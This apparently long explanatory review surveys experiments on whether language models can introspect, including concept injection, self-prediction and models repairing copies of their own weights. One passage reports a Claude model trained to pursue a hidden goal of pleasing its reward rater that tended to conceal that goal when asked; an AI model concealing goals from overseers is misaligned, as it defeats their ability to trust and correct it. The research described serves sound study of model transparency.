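They also asked four newer models to write factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game) at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. The models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. When the researchers used only clearly high and clearly low temperatures, the models did no better than chance, and they judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models judged it.

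These results count against those four models having introspection even in the lightweight sense, which requires a report to be accurate. But the test was not a fair repetition of the original, because the Gemini models used by Comșa and Shanahan were no longer available. The two researchers had picked the older of their models because its writing varied more with temperature, so the writing of newer models may give fewer clues to the temperature.

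Temperature is also an odd choice for testing privileged access. The program applies it after the network has computed its scores, so no hidden state contains it when the model chooses its first word. After that, the model can infer the temperature only from the words it has already written, which anyone can read. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) takes the same view of the temperature reports and contrasts them with hunger, which a person can notice without watching her own behaviour. A model's failure to detect its temperature is therefore weak evidence about whether it could report something its hidden states contain.

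### Knowing whether it knows the answer

A model's chance of being right is a more promising thing for it to report, because that chance depends on what the model has learned. In the usual test, a model sees a question and, without answering, predicts how likely it is to answer correctly. If its predictions are well calibrated, it will correctly answer about 80 of every 100 questions to which it assigns an 80 percent chance.

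Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict their own success in 2022, and this worked to some extent. Binder and colleagues consider the results mixed but generally positive evidence that a model predicts its own success better than another model trained to predict it. They suggest that the model may internally produce a range of possible answers and report how strongly it favours one. The models tested were about as capable as GPT-3, so the results are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

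Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found part of a mechanism for recognising what the model knows. By default, a group of features makes the model say it doesn't have enough information. When a question mentions someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress this response and the model answers. When the name is unknown, as with Michael Batkin, the default response remains.

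The researchers then switched on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and Claude repeatedly said that he plays chess. This is better evidence than a correct forecast alone, because it shows that the model's current state determines whether it says it doesn't know. The features sometimes switch on wrongly when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, and the model then makes up an answer.

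It is less clear whether this state is about the model itself. Claude has learned most about famous people, so the features might represent fame rather than Claude's own knowledge. An outsider who knew how famous Jordan and Batkin were could also guess which question Claude would answer. A better test would use facts that are obscure to most people but appeared often in one model's training.

### Habits and preferences learned in training

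A model may also be able to describe its own lasting tendencies. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained some models to write insecure code and others to make risky decisions, without ever describing the behaviour to them. When asked, the models could describe what they did, for instance by saying that their code was insecure.

These reports describe dispositions stored in the weights, but they may not come from inspecting those dispositions. Song and colleagues suggest that the original training data may already have linked such code with descriptions of it as dangerous. If so, a model could have learned to produce the code and the description together. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that Bozoukov and colleagues later found that a single vector in the hidden states can capture this kind of self-description, which would make the mechanism quite simple.

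Models don't always report what they have learned. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of getting high scores from the system that rated its answers. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but researchers found features representing it inside the model.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) devised a test in which ordinary associations can't supply the answer, because the preferences are random. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated and extended it. They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. One was Gregor Samsa, from Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, choosing between washing machines. Each character had a hidden weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, such as price or noise, and preferred the option with the higher total

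U = Σ p(i) × r(i),

where p(i) is the weight of attribute i and r(i) is how far the option lies along the range of that attribute, from 0 to 1. Suppose a character gives noise a weight of −100 and customer rating a weight of 50, and the other attributes are equal. A hotel with a noise level of 0.2 and a rating of 0.5 scores −20 + 25 = 5. One with a noise level of 0.4 and a rating of 1 scores −40 + 50 = 10, so the character picks the noisier hotel.

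The researchers showed the model the choices but not the weights. They then asked it how heavily it had weighted each attribute, using a separate conversation so that it couldn't reread its earlier choices. The results for one model, Qwen3-32B, changed greatly during training.

| Stage of training | Correlation of choices with the hidden weights | Correlation of reports with the model's own choices |
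|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage, the model chose well but could not accurately report how it was choosing. By the later stage its reports were accurate, even though nobody had trained it to make them. Smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately.

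Atkinson and colleagues think the difference lies in where the model stores its preferences. As training continued, this information moved into earlier layers, where the parts of the network that produce descriptions may be able to use it. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a smaller model, its reports became much more accurate. They also estimated which of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two sets overlapped more in models that reported accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in those that did not.

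The accurate reports therefore seem to draw on the same stored preferences that produce the choices, rather than on a separate description the model memorised. A direct intervention supports this. The researchers ranked groups of the newly trained weights by how much they mattered for one task, switched off all but the top-ranked groups and tested the model on the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer groups of weights than the others to recover the same share of the training's effect. But the method is better at telling accurate and inaccurate models apart as groups than at classifying individual models. Their similarity scores overlap, so a low score is not strong evidence that a particular model reports inaccurately, and a few models may report accurately for the wrong reasons.

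One could also object that the model has learned about Gregor Samsa rather than itself, as an actor knows the tastes of the character he plays. The experiment does not show privileged access either, because an outsider could work out the preferences from the choices. The researchers did this to check the reports, using only 16 decisions per character.

### Models trained to explain their own computations

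All the reports so far concern what a model does, knows or prefers. In 2025, Li and colleagues instead trained models to describe what happens inside them, using interpretability experiments, which reveal how a network computes its outputs, to supply the right answers. For example, a model might be asked what one of its features represents, or what would happen to its output if someone replaced a particular hidden state.

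Li reports that models explained their own computations better than other models could on three types of question, and that the advantage was greatest with few training examples. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to self-inspection as defined here, because the right answers concern the model's own components.

Some answers are easy to guess, though. In the phrase "Paris is the capital of", the words "Paris" and "capital" affect the next word more than "the" does, and a model could get this right without any knowledge of its own workings. Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so the explanations it has learned may no longer be true.

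Li also gives a reason for the advantage, similar to the argument about near-twins. A model that explains itself can use representations it already has, whereas an outsider must first learn to translate them. An outsider built in the same way, or started from the same weights, would have less to translate and should get some of the same benefit. Part of the advantage may therefore come from similarity rather than from being the same system. The advantage could still be useful in practice, since training a model to explain itself would take fewer examples than training an outsider to do it.

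The type of question also affects whether the model has to consult its current state. A model could in principle store what a feature usually represents in its weights, as it might store the capital of France, because this is a fixed fact. The effect of altering a hidden state while the model processes a particular sentence depends on that sentence, so a memorised answer is less likely to work.

Researchers have not settled whether any of this amounts to privileged access. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still treat it as a hypothesis. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) says its results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without special training. It proposes testing for privileged access by training a different model to predict the first model's response, the same kind of comparison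 Binder and colleagues made.

### From a description to a repair

Suppose Claude began to get sums wrong because the path that finds the last digit had developed a fault. Anyone who relied on Claude's explanation that it carries the 1 would look for the fault in a step that may not exist. A model trained to predict its own answers would do better, since it might correctly predict that it would say 94, but it could not identify 94 as wrong or locate the source of the error. A model that could accurately forecast its own success might detect that it was unreliable at sums, which would at least give someone a place to start looking.

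In these experiments, nobody asked a model to repair anything. People chose the questions, checked the reports and changed the weights, even when they changed the weights to see whether the model would notice.

Li hopes to connect models' descriptions of themselves more closely with their behaviour. Training a medical model to say that it ignores a patient's own guess about the diagnosis might lead it to ignore such guesses. A user could also ask a model to stop taking gender into account, and the model would change its internal procedure. These are goals for future research. In the medical example, people would still have to notice the fault and decide what the model should say about itself.

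## Experiments on whether models notice changes to their internal states

Besides asking a model about itself and checking its answers, researchers can alter a hidden state while the model is running and ask it whether it notices a change. Because they made the change, they know the right answer, and nothing in the conversation reveals it to the model.

### How concept injection works

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models notice changes to their internal states using a method called *concept injection*, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The method starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents a concept. To make one for "bread", he asked the model to tell him about bread and recorded the hidden state at one layer just before the reply began. He did the same for many other words and subtracted the average of their hidden states from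 the one for bread. This cancelled out what the requests had in common, leaving mostly what was specific to bread.

He then added the vector to the model's hidden states at that layer while it was answering a different question:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the normal hidden state, v is the vector and α is the strength of the injection. If the recording for bread were (2, 5, 1) and the average were (1, 1, 1), v would be (1, 4, 0). At a strength of 2, a hidden state of (3, 0, 2) would become (5, 8, 2). Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The later layers process the altered state as they would any other.

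A researcher first tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and lasts throughout the reply. Control trials use exactly the same words without an injection, to measure how often the model falsely reports one.

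Another Claude model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because a model with "bread" added to its hidden states tends to start talking about bread, and could then infer from its own words that something was wrong. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and only then said it had detected a thought.

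### What Claude detected

Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well. None of the publicly released Claude models falsely reported an injected thought in 100 control trials. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, and choosing the best layer and strength somewhat inflates the 20 percent figure. Even so, luck is a poor explanation for a model correctly naming the injected thought on a fifth of trials while never reporting one on control trials.

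The injections had to be of moderate strength, because Opus 4.1 usually missed weak ones and strong ones disrupted its replies. After a strong injection of "dust", it described a speck of dust as though it could see one. In another trial, with "ocean", it denied detecting any thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey also checked whether the vectors made the model more likely to say yes to any question. He injected them while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answered no to, and it did not say yes more often. In another version, he invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so that it could talk about bread without claiming to have noticed an injection. It still detected the injected thought in 18 percent of 50 trials.

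The explanation at the start made a large difference. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent. But only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

He also tested whether models use their earlier states without being asked to introspect. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's response, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the vector afterwards did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to check the word against a stored trace of what it was about to say.

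### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria, including accuracy, grounding and internality. *Accuracy* means that the description is correct. *Grounding* means that it depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. If a model calls itself a neural network because its developers trained it to, its answer is accurate but not grounded. *Internality* means that the state affects the description within the network, not through words the model has already written.

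The last criterion, *metacognitive representation*, is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates the part of a network that makes it say "love", then asks the model what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the stimulation supplies the word "love". The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model may not have represented anything about its own state before it finished the sentence. To meet the criterion, it needs a *second-order representation*, an internal state that represents something about another internal state of the same system.

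This is why the experiment starts with a yes-or-no question. A vector for bread pushes the model towards the word "bread", but has no obvious connection with the word "yes", so Lindsey thinks a yes answer requires some internal recognition that a state is out of place. He acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that he has not found the representation itself.

### Apples instead of volcanoes

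Other researchers soon questioned whether models had really noticed anything. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Victor Godet found in November 2025 that injections pushed one open model towards "yes" on absurd questions, such as whether 1 + 1 = 3, about as much as on the question about injected thoughts. He later found that a model could still detect injections at above-chance rates when the question didn't call for a yes or no answer.

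In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 percent of its coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 percent. Llama's highest rates were 32 percent for reporting an injection and 13 percent for naming the concept. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

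The wrong answers were remarkably uniform. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models could partly make out the injected concept, one would expect near misses, such as "mountain" for "volcano". Instead, they fell back on common, concrete and pleasant words. (In Lindsey's experiments too, "apple" was among the words most often chosen by a version of Claude Opus 4 that gave false alarms.)

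Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. On their account, correct names come from the injection itself, which keeps pushing the model towards the concept until the word appears in its reply. Three further results support this:

- When they made the model say the concept word beforehand, it named the concept much more often but detected the injection only slightly more often. In one layer of Qwen, correct naming rose from 6 to 24 percent.
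- When they stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in a middle or late layer.
- Wrong names appeared about 12 words into the reply on average. Right ones came later, after as many as 43 words for one layer.

This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, who may know that something affected them and then guess at what it was.

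The paper also gives reason to doubt that the models can detect injections at all. At many layers, a model that had received an injected thought was as likely to say that *another* model had received one as to say that it had itself. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen said in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 percent that it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still think that it introspects at those layers. But a substantial share of its yes answers probably don't come from self-knowledge.

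"Content-agnostic" may also be slightly too strong. In Lindsey's tests, Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract ideas such as justice and betrayal, and Macar and colleagues found that the model they studied detected "trees" in 97 percent of trials and "monuments" in none. The injected concept therefore affects whether a model notices the injection, even if the model cannot identify the concept.

### When the prompt does the pushing

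In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ask what models are detecting in these experiments. In Lindsey's design, the model is in an unusual state on every trial with an altered hidden state, so a model that notices only that something is odd will do as well as one that notices the alteration.

To separate the two, they added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The prompt began with about twenty lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "The answer to everything is sushi", and they left the hidden states unchanged. A model that can recognise injections should not report one in these trials, but four of the five open models often did. For three of the five, the table gives the share of trials in which each model reported an injection when it could answer only "injection" or "no injection".

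| Model | Nothing done | Real injection | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the prompt was obsessively about a concept as when its hidden states really contained one. These reports need not be mistakes about its own states. The model has just read that it can't stop thinking about sushi, and is then asked whether a thought has entered its mind. "Yes" is a reasonable answer, because the model has no option to answer that the prompt put the thought there.

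The next version of the test included that option. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B classified 40 percent of real injections as injections and 38 percent as prompt manipulations. It classified 17 percent of the prompt-only trials as injections and 28 percent as prompt manipulations. It therefore reported an injection more often when there was one, but it was far from reliable, and results varied widely between concepts. The other models did no better.

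These failures may not be specific to introspection. Llama said that nothing had happened in 55 percent of the prompt-only trials, although the manipulation was plain text, such as twenty lines about sushi, at the top of the prompt. Llama may simply be bad at the task. Singh and colleagues also injected vectors earlier in the network than Lindsey did. They searched for the layer at which each model did best, which in their main tests was always between the second and the eighth, while Lindsey's was two-thirds of the way through. A vector added that early passes through nearly the whole network, as a word in the prompt does, so a model might well have trouble distinguishing the two.

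Singh and colleagues conclude that a model's success in Lindsey's experimental design does not show that it can recognise interventions on its hidden states. They do not claim that language models cannot introspect, and they think training could probably teach a model to tell the two kinds of trial apart. They could not run their test on the Claude models Lindsey used, because only Anthropic can alter those models' hidden states.

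### Labels that anyone could predict

The same paper re-examines a test by Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who gave a model short descriptions of actions, such as a parent expressing love or hatred to a crying baby. Each description came with a label, 0 or 1, computed from the model's hidden states as it read that description. After enough examples, the model could predict the labels of new descriptions. Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that the model could monitor its own activity.

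But a label can come from a hidden state and still be predictable from the text. If the hidden state mostly reflects whether an action is wrong, anyone who notices that the sentences labelled 1 describe bad behaviour can predict the next label. Singh and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier on only the words' initial vectors, before the network had processed them. On one version of the task, the classifier matched or beat the model. They also built labels from a direction in the hidden states unrelated to right and wrong. A model that could read its own states should still have predicted these labels, but the tested model's accuracy fell almost to the level expected from always giving the more common label.

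They raise the same objection to a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which models predicted how strongly they would hold to a fact when the prompt contradicted it. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", made these predictions at least as well as Llama and Gemma did.

The classifiers show that the original tasks can be done without privileged access. The result for arbitrary labels is harder to interpret, because a model might have some access to its own states and still be unable to learn an arbitrary combination of thousands of numbers from a few hundred examples.

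### Why a correct report may not be enough

Singh and colleagues argue that even a model that had privileged access and passed their own three-option test would not thereby show introspection in the strong sense, which also requires second-order representations.

They start from the fact that every computation in a language model uses hidden states. When a model judges that a film review is positive, its answer depends on a hidden state that represents the review's tone, but nobody would call this introspection. They compare this with computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, whereas a *reflective* program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

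They then imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state become too large. The rule could detect injections accurately, and its reports would depend on the network's internal state. Yet it would resemble a thermostat whose metal strip bends with the temperature. Engineers can explain everything the strip does without saying that it represents the temperature.

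No level of accuracy can settle the matter, so Singh and colleagues list other evidence that would help. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the model should use it, for instance to make the model's answers more cautious. Researchers should also be able to separate it from the cue that triggers it, for example by making the numbers large without an intervention.

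Requiring a second-order representation is reasonable if the question is whether a model has anything like an inner sense. But a detector without one could still be very useful for finding faults, as a smoke alarm is, provided that it responded to faults and indicated where they were.

### The circuits behind detection

Unlike psychologists, researchers who study open models can look for the mechanism directly. Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, did so in Gemma 3 27B, which detected about 39 percent of injections at the settings they used.

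They found two groups of features. *Gate features*, in later layers, are active when nothing unusual is happening and make the model more likely to answer "No". *Evidence carriers*, in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Hundreds of thousands of these carriers each respond weakly to some kinds of change. When enough of them respond, the gates become inactive and the model can answer "Yes".

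Interventions support this account. Returning the gates to their normal levels during an injection reduced detection from about 40 to 10 percent. Copying the gates' suppressed levels into runs with no injection led the model to claim it detected one in up to 25 percent of trials. Naming the concept depended much less on the gates and used largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion that detection and naming are different processes.

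Detection is unlikely to be merely a side effect of vectors that happen to point towards "yes". If it were, reversing a vector should turn a yes into a no. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between the two vectors, in each direction. The model detected the injection in both directions for 23 percent of pairs. They argue that the circuit behind detection comes from later training. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, false alarms fell to almost zero only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one better than the other.

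The sceptics can accept most of this, because a circuit that makes the model answer "no" by default, until enough unusual activity switches it off, is close to the general anomaly detector they proposed. It would help to know whether Singh and colleagues' prompt-only trials suppress the same gates. If they did, the circuit would be responding to unusual activity from any source.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. Their prompt contained ten labelled words, and they injected a vector at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Only its first token counted, so it could not get clues from its own reply. Random guessing among the ten words would be right 10 percent of the time.

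| Model | Right word, after an injection | "None", with no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The scores are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and some of the individual results were poor. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13 percent of the trials with no injection. The researchers also used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the scores would probably be lower for randomly selected concepts.

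Zou and colleagues traced the answers to *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. In each model, a group of 32 heads influenced whether the model reported a position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which one. When the researchers injected at one word but made those later heads attend to another, the models most often reported the word the heads attended to. Macar and colleagues had found no single head that mattered much, but they studied a different task in a larger model.

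Two controls bear on the sceptics' argument. When Zou and colleagues put the concept word itself into the text, without an injection, the models rarely picked it out. They also failed to locate random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, so they were not just reacting to large numbers, as the imagined rule would. (One unexpected word among ten is admittedly a gentler manipulation than twenty lines about sushi.)

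Zou and colleagues also deny that detecting anomalies and introspecting are mutually exclusive. They count detecting an anomaly as introspective access if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it without simply translating it into words. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "introspection". Their experiment shows that small models can report where a change occurred, which takes more than a general sense that something is wrong, but it doesn't show that the models represent the change *as* a change to their own states.

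### Training models to report injections

Models can become much better at noticing changes to their internal states with very little training. Macar and colleagues trained one vector on 400 concepts, added it to Gemma, and tested the model on 100 other concepts. Gemma detected injected concepts 75 percentage points more often, and both detected and correctly named them 55 points more often, with no false alarms. They also removed the direction in Gemma's hidden states that makes it refuse requests. At a lower injection strength, this raised detection from 11 to 64 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7 percent. They suspect that models learn in training to deny having thoughts, and that this hides an ability they already have.

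Even the prompt can greatly affect detection. In a study by Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), which Macar and colleagues describe, giving a Qwen model an accurate explanation of how introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa trained another Qwen model to detect injections. It detected up to 95.5 percent of them and named 71.2 percent of concepts that were not in its training, again without false alarms. The training also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

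These gains leave the sceptics' main question open, because training may create a new detector rather than reveal an ability the model already had. Singh and colleagues therefore tested only models without such training.

A model's report about its internal state can also be accurate without being caused by that state. Suppose a researcher makes a model cautious by adding a vector, and the same vector directly makes the word "cautious" more likely. The model will correctly say that it is cautious, but it would say so even if the vector had not changed its decisions. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett called this *causal bypassing* in 2025. They consider the yes-or-no question about injected thoughts the strongest existing test against it, since a vector for bread has no direct link to the idea of an injection. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* reports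 some success in training models to avoid the problem.

### Whether models can control their hidden states

Repairing a fault requires changing something as well as noticing it, so several researchers have asked whether a model can change its own hidden states on request. Lindsey told Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their hidden states resembled the vector for that word more strongly than when he told them not to think about it, though most of the models still represented it a little even then. In Opus 4.1 the resemblance disappeared by the last layer, so the word had no effect on what the model wrote.

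But the instruction names the word, so the model only has to carry information forward from its prompt. Attention heads do this all the time, and it requires no information about the model's own states. Ji-An and colleagues' test of control has a similar weakness. They asked models to produce the activity associated with one of two labels, and a model could do this by writing an obviously kind or unkind sentence.

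*In-Context Neurofeedback* removes both shortcuts. Koshiro Aoki and colleagues told each model to repeat one fixed sentence and maximize its score. After each repetition, the model received a score from 0 to 100 that reflected, for example, how positive its hidden states were while it wrote the sentence. The researchers did not tell the model what the score measured. People can succeed at a similar task, enlarging a circle on a screen by changing their brain activity without knowing what controls the circle's size.

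Over 50 rounds, the four models did not learn to do this reliably. In one typical test, measured positivity rose about as much when the researchers rewarded negativity or gave random scores as when they rewarded positivity. Some comparisons showed statistically significant control, but the effects were small and differed between models and datasets.

This supports the sceptics on control, though the task is very demanding. A model has to find one direction among thousands from 50 numbers, and it isn't allowed to vary the text. A model that fails might still be able to adjust a state if it knew which one to adjust.

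### Which states a model can put into words

Almost all of these experiments favour the models because they use vectors that researchers made from words. A model can turn a vector made from requests to talk about bread into the word "bread" because of how the vector was made, but many of the model's other states may have no corresponding word. According to Zou and colleagues, Wes Gurnee and colleagues addressed this question in 2026 by characterising which representations a model can put into words.

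Other results suggest that this ability has considerable limits. When Lindsey injected random vectors into Opus 4.1, the model noticed none until the strength reached 8, although 2 had been enough for concept vectors. Even at 8, it noticed only 9 in 100, and the words it offered followed no pattern. Macar and colleagues found that the concept vectors that pushed Gemma most strongly towards the concept's own name also tended to lie further along the direction that separates detected concepts from missed ones.

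A success rate of 20 percent for injected words therefore doesn't mean that a model can report on 20 percent of its processing. The share could be much smaller, because a model can carry out most steps of a computation without naming them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds numbers by two paths but describes neither when it explains how it adds. None of these experiments measures the share. Measuring it would require an agreed way to count states and a sample that did not consist of named concepts.

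### Whether more capable models detect more

Lindsey suggests that introspection improves with general ability, because Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models he tested and also did best. The evidence is weak. Among the other Claude models, detection had little to do with capability. The models also differed in many other ways, including how Anthropic trained them to talk about themselves. Versions that Anthropic trained not to refuse requests sometimes did much better than their public counterparts, and sometimes gave many false alarms.

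Comparisons between open models don't help much. Lederman and Mahowald got more detections from Qwen3-235B than from the larger Llama 405B. In Singh and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B detected injections more often than Opus 4.1 had in Lindsey's, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5 72B detected none. Detection rates from different prompts, layers and strengths probably can't be compared, so Llama's higher rate is not good evidence that a 2024 model knows itself better than Claude does.

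Refusals are a further reason for caution. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised its detection rate by 53 percentage points, far more than the gap between Claude models, without making it more capable. A better test would compare models of several sizes that had the same training and the same help in reporting what they detect. Lindsey's experiments also predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they provide no evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

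### From an injected concept to a faulty component

A model that names an injected concept has identified something a researcher just added. A fault acquired in training is harder to notice because it is part of the model's normal operation. The reasoner that ignores how rare a disease is, for example, runs the same faulty step for every patient. Its hidden states all have their usual values, so a detector of unusual states would miss the fault. To notice it, the reasoner would have to compare the step with what it should do rather than with what it usually does.

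Zou and colleagues' models can sometimes identify which of ten words a researcher interfered with. If the model could similarly notice that something went wrong at the words "one in 1,000", that would be a useful clue, but it wouldn't show which component was at fault. Every layer processes those words, using billions of weights, and the fault could lie in any layer or in how several work together. To fix the fault, the model would also need to know which weights to change and by how much.

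None of these studies damaged one part of a network and asked the model which part it was, which would be a closer test of this problem. The model would have to name a layer or a group of weights with no clue in the text, and researchers could check its answer by repairing that part. Success would still not show that the model could find an ordinary fault, because fresh damage, like an injected vector, makes a model behave differently from usual.

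## Experiments in which models edit neural network weights, including their own

In November 2026, researchers ran something close to that test. They damaged a copy of a language model and asked the model to find and repair the damage. The model could read the copy's weights with ordinary software, so it did not have to sense the fault from within, as in concept injection. This makes the experiment a case of external self-study. The model could also change the copy, so the experiment covers self-correction as well as self-inspection.

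### Editing other networks

The work built on a blog post from the same month by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT. Training normally adjusts weights using *gradients*, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. Takehi and colleagues asked whether GPT-6 Astra could instead read a network's weights, reason about them and write better ones. They called this *weight-space programming*.

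In one experiment, Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the computer game Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), this network scored 517, while a network of the same design trained for 500 million steps scored 25. The trained network's score is so low that its training probably went badly, so the comparison may overstate Astra's skill. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes how Astra repaired a network of 171,664 weights that drives a car in a physics game, also in a single reply.

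Astra's repair of a language model is more relevant to insight. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 0.8 billion weights and often repeated itself until its answer reached the length limit. This time Astra could write code and run the model a limited number of times. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the hidden states, produced by two layers, and removed that direction by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016 percent of the model's weights. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93.0 to 33.1 percent, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

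Two follow-up studies, both described in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, qualify these results. Liu and Yang found that Astra, without tools, could reliably read networks of 353 weights but did worse with 3,457. Salloum and Ali built an optimisation method that uses no language model. It improved a language model more than Astra had, with fewer runs. However, they designed it from the published logs of Astra's work, so Astra contributed to the method.

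### A model repairs a copy of itself

Astra is far more capable than the networks it edited. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead gave Qwen3.5 27B, an openly available model with 27 billion weights, a copy of itself to edit. At each turn, the model could run Python code that read or replaced the copy's weights, have the copy answer practice math problems, or request the copy's hidden states on texts the model chose. It could run code up to 200 times and the copy up to 20 times. (Fan and colleagues call each run of the copy a forward pass, although one run could produce hundreds of answers.) The software blocked gradients and all training.

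The model could test an edit by having the copy answer the same problems with and without the edit, using the same random seeds. It then saw how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

For the repair test, Fan and colleagues chose one matrix, or table of weights, in layer 30 of 64. Each row of the matrix produces one of the numbers that the layer adds to the hidden state. They overwrote eight neighbouring rows with random numbers about 200 times as large as the usual weights. The copy then solved none of its 64 starting problems. They told the model only that some of the copy's values were corrupted, as might happen in a memory fault.

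The model's first guesses were wrong. It found that the copy's hidden states grew from about 0.5 in the first layer to about 225 in the last, and concluded that the fault lay in the earliest layers. When it reduced the largest weights there, the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 31.2 to 68.8 percent. It then compared the largest weight with the median in each of the matrices that most layers use to write their output. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in the layer-30 matrix, and no more than 162.3 times the median in any other.

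Finding the matrix didn't immediately lead to a repair. The model first limited the weights in layers 0 and 30 to five times the median, which made the copy worse. It then tried a gentler rule,

w′ = 15m if w > 15m, and w′ = −15m if w < −15m,

where m is the median size of the weights in the matrix, and all other weights stay the same. In the layer-30 matrix m was about 0.0072, so the largest damaged weight fell from 10.1 to 0.108. The model also reset some other parameters, saw that this hurt, and undid it. In a final test with full-length answers, 16 answers changed from wrong to right and none the other way, so it submitted the edit.

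| Version of the model | Accuracy on 200 new problems |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5% |
| Damaged | 0.0% |
| Damaged, with the model's whole repair | 33.0% |
| Damaged, with only the change to the layer-30 matrix | 55.0% |
| Damaged, with only the changes to other matrices | 0.5% |

The model correctly located the worst damage but overestimated how far it extended. It had decided that nearly all layers were corrupted, so it also applied its rule to 19 sound matrices. If it had changed only the matrix it named, the copy would have recovered almost completely. Trained networks normally have some large weights, and reducing them evidently did harm.

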